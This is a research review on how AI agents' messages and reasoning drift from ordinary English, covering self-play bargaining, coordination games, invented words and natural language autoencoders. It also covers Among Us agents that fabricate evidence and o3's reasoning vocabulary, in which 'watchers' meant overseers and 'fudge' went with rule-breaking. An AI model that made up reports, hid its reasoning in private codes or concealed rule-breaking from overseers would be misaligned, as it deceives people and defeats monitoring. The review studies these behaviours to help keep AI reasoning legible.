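Random guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time, so agents that had only drawn for themselves were hard for strangers to understand. In the largest groups of digit players, strangers did almost as well as members. Training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number, so training should have taken much longer if every pair had needed its own convention.

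Groups with many senders and one receiver, or many receivers and one sender, helped far less, and understanding between strangers rose only slightly as these groups grew. Agarwal and colleagues used groups of this kind, so they may have missed much of the benefit that larger, fully mixed groups could bring.

The result may not carry over to English, because a sketch can resemble what it depicts and a word usually cannot. As the groups grew, their sketches became more like drawings that Kim had optimised purely for resemblance to the image, and the agents whose sketches were closest to these drawings were also the best understood by strangers. Separate groups could arrive at the same drawings because their sketches came to resemble the same images. The word "child" does not resemble a child, so agents that write English depend on what they learned from human text to keep using words in the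 same way. Even in the largest groups, the sketches remained highly abstract to people, so machines that have never met can understand each other through messages that people would struggle to read.

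## Language-model agents that coordinate in ordinary English

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly learned their English from one small dataset, which may have made drift easier. Large language models begin with far stronger English. In the best-tested case, a model that practised bargaining with its own copies also did much better with people, but a stricter version of the same game led it to reverse the meaning of its proposals. Researchers who train such models together have rarely tested whether people understand the messages.

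### Bargaining practice that carried over to people

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the game of books, hats and balls using filtered behaviour cloning, in which the model imitates its own more successful games. In their main experiments, they gave the model no human dialogues and did not penalise drift.

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, with only the rules and their private values in the prompt.
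2. Each game produces two records, one from each player's side.
3. The researchers keep the records with above-average scores and fine-tune the model to imitate them.
4. The new model plays the next 500 games, for up to ten rounds.

The model played the original game and a cooperative version in which each player receives the sum of both players' scores. People recruited online played 1,175 games with the models.

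| Game and measure | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Original rules, games with a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, average score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Cooperative, games with a deal | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

If the copies had relied on a private code, they should have scored far lower with people than with each other. Most of the gain came from making fewer basic errors, which helps with any partner. At first GPT-3.5 made up items, misstated its values or entered a division that contradicted what it had just agreed. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, and under the original rules it found such problems in 27 percent of messages before training and 6 percent after. The model did not learn to strike better bargains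 with people, since its scores in the games with them that ended in a deal did not rise over the ten rounds.

Under the original rules, dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. Cooperative dialogues became much longer, often because the players listed their exact values. The English stayed readable in both cases, and Liao and colleagues suggest three reasons, which they did not test. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt to itself, stronger models may resist drift better, and a model that has learned from many writers may act like a population of partners.

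The model's cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 before the tenth round and seems to have fallen by the end of training. The best possible average was 15, so a score of 11.6 requires deals in at least about 77 percent of games, and by the end the rate was 64 percent. Co-adaptation could explain the decline, but so could tiresome messages, since some people didn't read the longest ones in full. In another run, which started from GPT-4 dialogues, the average score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6 between the second and third rounds, while the score with a copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6.

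### A proposal with its meaning reversed

In a third version of the game, each player's reward was its own score minus its opponent's. The model learned to enter the items that its opponent should receive, although the prompt told it to enter its own. For example, if the pool held three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agreed that the first would get a book and both hats, a model playing first would enter two books and a ball.

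| Players | First player enters | Second player enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rules | 1 book, 2 hats | 2 books, 1 ball | Deal |
| Both reverse them | 2 books, 1 ball | 1 book, 2 hats | Deal |
| Only the first reverses them | 2 books, 1 ball | 2 books, 1 ball | No deal |

Two copies with the same habit still produce entries that add up to the pool, although each receives the share meant for the other. When a copy plays with a person who follows the rules, the entries conflict, and roughly 95 percent of these games failed in preliminary tests. This is the same problem as the reversed cup and key, now in a large language model, and each entry looks normal.

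The reversal probably doesn't account for all of those failures, since a player in this version has little reason to agree to anything. Liao and colleagues noticed the habit while reading games and did not count how often it occurred. The entries also follow a fixed format rather than free English.

They attribute this to the shortage of successful games. If the model reproduces what it imitates, a filter that keeps a fraction *q* of the records can multiply the frequency of a habit by up to 1/*q*. Once most games succeed and the filter keeps about half the records, a habit can at most double in frequency in a round. But in the two other versions, only 6.8 percent of the first games ended in a deal, so a habit could become about 15 times as common in one round. If deals were as rare under strict competition, a few pairs that happened to reverse their entries could have supplied much of the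 next round's training data.

### Two conventions that both seem natural

Language models can also fail to coordinate without any training together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave models written descriptions of nine small games. In one, Cat & Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, which costs nothing, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which costs 5 points. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. (Alice can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.)

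The light could stand for either animal. If Alice thinks that Bob will read it her way with probability *p*, and that he will guess, signalling is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

on average. This exceeds the safe 5 points from removing the wall only if *p* is above 0.75. Without an agreed code, *p* is more like 0.5 and the signal is worth nothing, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It then chose light to mean cat, as the usual way of matching an action to the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called light for dog "the natural convention" and guessed wrong.

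Gemini 3 Pro did well in self-play because it kept to its choice. In cross-play with other models, scores fell well below 5, although each pairing played only ten games. Most models had no stable convention of their own. Several turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent after the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself. It seems to have assumed that the copy would make the same choice, and then always turned the light on.

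Renaming the signals as red and blue lights or translating the game's description into German also changed how often some models took the safe option. When models wrote their strategies as program code, many matched "cat" with "on" by placing each first in its pair, according to some order. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and matched "cat" with "off". An alphabetical rule would give different answers in English and German, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

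These code-writing models did much worse across separate runs than in self-play, but Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues found that such models coordinate well with strangers. The results may disagree partly because the earlier models received feedback from self-play, while Hayler and colleagues' models wrote their code from a description alone.

English leaves open whether a light means a cat, so a person in Bob's place would also have to guess. Alice and Bob never agreed on a code, as Paul Revere and the sexton did with the lanterns. This differs from language drift, in which English does settle what a message means but the trained partner interprets it differently, as with "punk". The reversed proposals are also drift, because the written rules fixed what an entry meant. Poor cross-play scores alone are not enough to tell the two problems apart. One check is to ask a person who knows the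 rules whether the message has a correct interpretation.

The models coordinated better when ordinary meaning pointed to an answer. In the game Hint-Guess, which rewards players for seeing how a hint relates to the available choices, models that acted directly through text matched earlier human results.

Hayler and colleagues tried a remedy that requires no prior contact between the models. They put the same short set of principles in every prompt, including a warning against signals that could be swapped for equivalent ones. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. The principles reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where partners had time to establish a convention by playing, the principles made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

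### New words for flags and photographs

A prompt can also directly lead a model away from English. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models that accept images play a referential game with ten pictures. They did not train the models.

With ordinary instructions and a limit of one word, GPT-4o made up words such as "blorple" and "Surfdog" for 46 percent of flags and 14 percent of photographs. It almost never did this when it could use two words. Qwen2-VL made up no words under the one-word limit.

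The researchers then asked GPT-4o to design a concise language for each set of pictures. Each language typically had about ten words, close to one per picture. With descriptions of about ten characters, two copies that used the new language found the right flag 89 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent in ordinary English. A copy that did not know about the new language did worse, by 10 to 15 percentage points on flags and by 30 to 40 on scenes made of simple solid shapes.

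Fifteen people also tried to pick the right flag from ten, knowing only English.

| Description by GPT-4o | People | GPT-4o, without the word list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English, up to five words | 85% | 97% |
| Invented language, one word | 43% | 71% |

Part of the fall from 85 to 43 percent may be due to length, because the invented descriptions were also shorter. GPT-4o's success with its own English descriptions of flags fell from 94 percent with a five-word limit to 78 percent with a one-word limit. Testing people with one-word descriptions in ordinary English would have separated the effect of length from that of the invented language, but Carmeli and colleagues did not do this. People still did far better than the 10 percent expected from guessing, perhaps because many of the new words combine familiar ones.

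Asked for messages that outsiders would find hard to interpret, the models produced descriptions that people understood less well than ordinary English.

These inventions came from instructions or tight limits, not from two agents adapting to each other. They are also easy to spot, because "blorple" would get a poor fluency score and a reader who sees it knows they are missing its meaning.

### Paying for readable messages

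When language models train together on a reward, researchers often include a term that favours probable English. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Optima*, which trains two copies of Llama 3 8B to share information or check each other's reasoning. They sample many conversations for each task and score each one by

R = R_task − λ_token R_token + λ_loss / R_loss.

R_task measures the quality of the answer. R_token is the length of the conversation relative to the longest one sampled. R_loss comes from the original model's prediction loss on the conversation, so the last term is larger when the original model assigns the text a higher probability. The agents then learn from the best conversations, either by imitating them or by learning to prefer better messages to worse ones.

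In one task, each agent had only some of the documents needed to answer a question. The table compares training with and without the readability term, for the version that alternated between the two ways of learning. F1 measures the word overlap between the agents' answer and the correct one.

| Training | F1 | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| With the readability term | 74.2 | 54.9 |
| Without it | 66.7 | 38.1 |

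The term made conversations longer and answers better, much as the constraints helped the translating agents. However, Sullivan and Koller mention a penalty that made a model's text more readable but harmed its performance.

In one example, the question was which of two films came out later. Without the readability term, an agent sent "1968" and a final answer, while with it the agent sent a small table with the film's title and year. A person could follow the table without knowing which document the agent had read, though it is hardly ordinary English. Chen and colleagues judged readability from such examples and the original model's loss. One model played both roles, so the task scores do not show whether an outsider could use the messages.

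*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead used a KL penalty. Its agents play a text version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify one impostor. Players move between rooms, and when someone finds a body, the group talks and then votes to eject a suspect.

A crewmate learns to listen by predicting the impostor from what it has seen and heard. It learns to speak from a reward equal to the change in the total probability that the crewmates give to the true impostor. If a message raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.5 for each of three crewmates, the reward is 0.9. Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained by reinforcement learning on game results alone.

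The models started with strong English, but this did not prevent structural drift. When the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning began writing random tokens within a few rounds. Liao and colleagues used no penalty and saw no similar drift, but their model was more capable and they trained it only to imitate its own best games.

In another failure, the crewmates stopped talking rather than writing bad English. When they all learned at once, they sometimes began sending blank messages and voting out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game until the impostor could adapt. Keeping one crewmate's model fixed while the others learned prevented it.

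The final agents accused suspects and gave evidence in readable sentences, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", but they sometimes made the evidence up. A person would take that sentence as a report of something the speaker saw, and if the listening agents do too, a false report is a lie. But the listeners train on the impostor's true identity, so they could learn to treat the sentence as a reliable accusation that means "vote for Green", whether or not anyone saw Green leave. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this. One could test it by comparing how trained crewmates and people respond to true and false sightings of the same player.

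*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also rewards influence, training models on objectives for reading other players and swaying group decisions. A message's influence on other models may not depend on what a person would understand from it.

| Study | Source of the behaviour | Readability term | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Imitation of the model's own best games | None | Yes, as bargaining partners |
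| Hayler and colleagues | Prompts | None | No |
| Carmeli and colleagues | Prompts | None | Yes, as listeners |
| Chen and colleagues | Training on high-reward conversations | Original model's loss | No |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in a group | KL penalty | No |

Two of the four studies used a readability term and the other two involved people, but none reports doing both. They therefore give no direct evidence that such terms keep messages understandable when language models learn together. Wright and Suhr's experiment with photographs comes closest, since it combined a KL penalty with human listeners, but the listener used in training was frozen. A direct test would train both agents, vary the strength of the penalty, and compare how well a partner and a person act on the same messages.

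### A writer and a reader trained together

Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into English, train both the writer and the reader of that English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The writer and reader first learn from explanations that another language model wrote, then train together. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses Qwen3-8B, this joint stage runs for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

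*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a KL penalty in the joint stage that uses the writer from before that stage as its reference model. The reference model also receives the internal activity as input, so the penalty can respond to odd content. But the penalty can only hold the writer to what its earlier version would have written, which may have been wrong.

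*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that most of the writer's claims were implausible, meaning that they did not fit the text the model was reading. An example would be describing a baking recipe as being about dogs. Only 21 percent of the claims were plausible before the joint stage, and 7.6 percent were afterwards. Denamganaï notes that a writer that started with implausible claims supported nearly the same quality of reconstruction, with about a tenth as many plausible claims. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which reports that explanations become more informative during training.

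Implausible claims could be private signals or just filler. To tell these apart, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. If changing a false claim made it worse, the reader was relying on that claim. The main test used toy models and texts made by filling in a fixed template, so the true content was always known.

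All five runs of standard training produced such codes. The difference between how often the reader relied on a claim and how often the claim was true ranged from 30 to 80 percentage points. With an independently trained reader, reliance on the coded words fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. The new reader still relied on true claims, so it was not simply worse. One code used a gap whose content the model had not yet reached in the text. The model could only guess at the word, but the trained reader could still use the guess as a signal.

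Dingeto removed the codes in these toy models by training the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its internal activity. Changing the writer's reward had not helped.

The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had a different problem because its reader relied on the general topic. Changing a specific claim affected the reconstruction only about 2 percent of the time, although the method probably misses some cases. Most of the details were therefore neither a code nor a dependable description.

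## Ordinary words with altered meanings in the reasoning of large models

In all the cases so far, a word with a new meaning had to have the intended effect on another agent. Large reasoning models also write text for their own use. Before answering, they write a chain of thought in which each step builds on the text before it. Because the same network writes and uses this text, a word can take on a new use without a second agent having to learn it.

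These models usually train on rewards for correct final answers. If *x* is the question, *z* the chain of thought and *y* the answer, the model gives *y* the probability

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*z* | *x*) π(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all possible chains. As with the cup and the key, swapping the meanings of two words throughout the reasoning would leave this sum, and so the reward, unchanged.

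This case differs from messages between agents in two ways. The questions are in human English, so the model must still respond to a word's usual meaning in a question, even if it uses the word differently in its reasoning. Later reasoning steps can also draw on the network's internal activity at earlier words, as well as on the words themselves. A word could therefore help by letting the network do more computation, regardless of which word it was.

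### The cost of the dog

Sullivan and Koller tested three small models on school mathematics problems. They trained some copies on reward and others by imitating written solutions. In one problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer, who charges $100 and offers a 30 percent discount. A Llama model trained on reward wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount and correctly answered that the grooming cost $70. The problem gives no price for the dog. The model's sentence is good English, but it uses "the cost of the dog" to mean the cost of the grooming.

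To measure how well other models could follow such reasoning, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain at ten points, from the very start to 90 percent of the way through. Three other language models then predicted the first model's answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the predictions were worse with chains from reward training than with chains from imitation, even when the two versions answered about equally accurately. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from separate reward-trained runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the imitation-trained models were, which suggests that the reasoning drifted differently in each run.

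Sullivan and Koller think drift comes with learning new ways to solve problems. Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would solve afterwards, and it mainly had to learn to stop once it had answered. Their explanation fits the results, but it rests on comparing one model with two others.

The test also measures more than word meanings. Llama's reward-trained chains often start by restating facts from the question one at a time, so half a chain may contain little of the calculation. Outsiders would guess badly from it even if every word kept its usual meaning. In a separate check, Sullivan and Koller replaced each chain with one of similar length from another question. The probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 in most of the Llama runs, so the models were using the text's content.

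### Overused words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, used stranger vocabulary. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI gave Apollo access to reasoning that users cannot normally see. To find unusual words, the researchers compared how often each word occurred in the reasoning and in general web text, then picked out those with the most extreme differences.

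In reasoning on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in web text. At that rate, a word that makes up one in ten million words on the web would make up six in every thousand words of the reasoning.

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* also lists "illusions", "marinade" and "vantage" among the overused words. Some unusual terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with breaking rules. "Illusions" and "overshadow" changed meaning from one passage to another, and often appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions". The researchers suggested that the vocabulary worked as an internal shorthand.

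A word count can show that a model overuses a word, but not that the word has a new meaning. "Marinade" would stand out just as much in the output of a model that wrote only recipes and used the word with its ordinary meaning. The count would also miss a word that changed meaning without becoming more common, so somebody still has to read the passages.

### When the new senses appeared

In March 2026, OpenAI reported how o3's use of the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed during a stage of training in which it learned from reward to solve problems, before safety training began. In five test scenarios, o3 rarely used these words early in the stage. Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whatever was scoring the answer. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, whereas words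 like "illusions" were easier to notice.

This is the best evidence that a word's use can shift during reward training in a large model, but part of the shift may come from a change of subject. Over the same period, o3 wrote more and more about how its work would be scored. A model that writes about scoring will naturally use "scoreboard" for whatever keeps the score, as a person might well do. The evidence for a new meaning would be stronger if a later version wrote "aggregator" where an earlier one wrote "grader".

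Proper names can also change meaning. METR, another organisation that tests AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to an outside organisation such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI notes that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for "nearly anything AI Safety or evaluation related". OpenAI found the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in its five scenarios.

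The most garbled passages seem to have a different origin from the altered word meanings. The finished o3 sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" over and over. Bronson Schoen, who worked on both studies, reports that these loops were much rarer before safety training, which included training the model to imitate written reasoning.

### Shorthand, habit or filler

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, lists six possible causes of odd reasoning text and notes that they can act together. One is that the odd text is a more efficient language. A model might start by using a few English words in a special sense, as o3 did with "watchers", and then add more because the new senses help it reach the answer.

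Another possibility is that the words do nothing. 1a3orn compares them to the lucky socks of an athlete who happened to wear them in a few winning games. Reward training can easily produce such habits because it rewards a whole chain of thought, not just the steps that made it succeed. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds four times. GRPO, a common training method, then gives every word in a successful attempt a push of +1 and every word in a failed one a push of −1. If "overshadow" appears in three of the successes and one of the failures, its net push is 3 − 1 = 2, although it may have contributed nothing. Later pushes will tend to cancel out if the word appeared by chance, but will keep favoring it if it usually follows good reasoning.

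The words could also be useful without meaning anything. 1a3orn suggests that filler might help a model stop repeating the same failed approach, much as a walk helps a person who is stuck. In one o3 passage, a long run of repeated words ends with "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back", and the reasoning then becomes clearer. This is only one passage, and the model might have recovered sooner without the repetition.

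A mixture of explanations seems most likely. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, the researcher Arun Jose argued that the odd words are not part of the reasoning in the ordinary sense but still help it somehow, perhaps by giving the network extra steps to compute, and Schoen agreed. This is plausible for the long loops, but "watchers" fits into its sentences as a noun with a recognisable meaning, so it seems unlikely to be mere filler.

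### Deleting and replacing the words

These explanations predict different patterns of results, so experiments could help to tell them apart. Researchers would edit a chain of thought, let the model continue from the edited text, and measure how often it still reached the right answer.

| Edit | If the words are shorthand | If they are an idle habit | If they are useful filler |
|---|---|---|---|
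| Delete them | Worse answers | Little change | Worse answers |
| Replace them with a plain paraphrase | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Replace them with unrelated words | Worse answers | Little change | Little change |

Deleting illegible passages is not enough to establish whether they are shorthand or filler. Sullivan and Koller cite a later paper by Jose in which removing such passages considerably harmed performance. This is evidence against the idea that all of them do nothing, but it leaves the other two explanations open. The paper covers several models, and some people who use them suspect that misconfigured servers produced some of the garbled text.

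As Jose pointed out in the comments, deleting these words can also cause a drop simply because the remaining text is unlike what the model normally writes. Deleting the same number of ordinary, unimportant words would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.

To find out what a word means in the model's reasoning, researchers would have to replace it with specific alternatives. If "watchers" means people who check the work, then substituting "reviewers" should change the next steps little, while "birdwatchers" should disrupt them. The result could vary between passages, and probably would for "illusions".

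### How "wait" changed

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and readers tend to take it as a sign of doubt. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training of many openly released models.

Training on reward rarely introduced the word "wait". In 17 of 18 training runs that started from models without the word, it stayed almost absent, although accuracy across the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. The word usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage, "wait" went from 0.04 uses per thousand tokens to about 4 when the developers added reasoning text to the data. Training on reward then raised it to about 12.7. An unusual word in a model's reasoning may therefore have appeared before the reward training that made it common.

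Kou and colleagues tested what the word "wait" signalled by giving OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added. They then checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reward training | 73.7% | 25.4% |

After training, "wait" became more common whether or not the opening contained an error. Its connection with errors grew stronger, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that the connection would be lost. If one opening in ten contained an error, a "wait" would have followed a real error 21 percent of the time before training and 24 percent afterwards. The absence of a "wait" also became better evidence that the opening was correct, because the model let far fewer errors pass without one.

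The form of "Wait" wore down as its use spread. The share written as "Wait" with a comma fell from 88.9 to 37.5 percent, doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. Linguists see similar wear in human languages when a word becomes a grammatical marker.

Reward training can also make a model stop using a word. Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to write "wait" by having it imitate 512 solutions, which brought the rate to 7.52 per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reward training, the word did not appear in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. The same training method did not make the word more frequent in OLMo-3 either. Its effect on the word therefore depends heavily on the starting model and the details of training, which makes it risky to generalise from o3.

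Another language model may misinterpret the reasoning. Kou and colleagues had experts judge whether each of 60 sentences from OLMo-3 revised an earlier step. The experts' labels, weighted to represent the full text, showed revisions rising from 1.3 to 15.9 percent over reward training. One language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent, although a second model's results were close to the experts'.

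### From odd phrases to ordinary sentences

These examples range from obviously odd text to sentences that seem ordinary. The last column is a judgement of how each would score on a typical fluency measure.

| Text | What has changed | Would a fluency score flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Disclaim illusions", repeated many times | The words form no clear statement | Yes, until the repetition becomes predictable |
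| "Redwood" for any safety test | A name has become a general term | Perhaps, since the name is rare |
| "Scoreboard" for whatever scores the answer | A familiar word has a wider sense | Probably not |
| "The total cost of the dog is $100" | The phrase refers to the grooming | No |
| "Wait" | Its link with errors has changed in strength | No |

A reader who has the question can easily spot the wrong sentence in the dog example, because the dog has no price. The word "wait" keeps its English meaning and produces no wrong sentence, so only a count over many solutions shows how much a reader can infer from it.

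### Later models

The o3 vocabulary lasted at least into GPT-5. METR's evaluation of that model contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" and sentences with stray quotation marks where a word should be. But the researchers who studied o3 did not find the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released openly. Schoen also describes the reasoning of newer models in the GPT-5 family as closer to ordinary English.

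The trend is uneven. Apollo found that 0.55 percent of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. Many of the non-Latin words made sense in their English sentences, so a reader who knew the other language could follow them. Jose reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 also produced strange reasoning, while Anthropic's models did not. Others who have read a lot of this text consider o3 an outlier and find R1 mostly clear.

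Researchers disagree about why some models write more plainly. Schoen suspects that developers train the reasoning to look readable, directly or by accident, and that without such training meanings drift. Sceptics reply that a model that starts with clear reasoning may keep it, and that o3's habits could be a quirk of its training. Companies disclose too little about their methods to settle this. Readable sentences are also weaker evidence for the sceptics than they seem, since training for readability could remove odd phrases like "disclaim illusions" but leave ordinary words with altered meanings, like "aggregator".

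Words used in unusual ways now reach users as well. Sullivan and Koller mention a tool that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". Programmers already say "land" for merging code, so some people share this convention with the model and can explain it to other readers.
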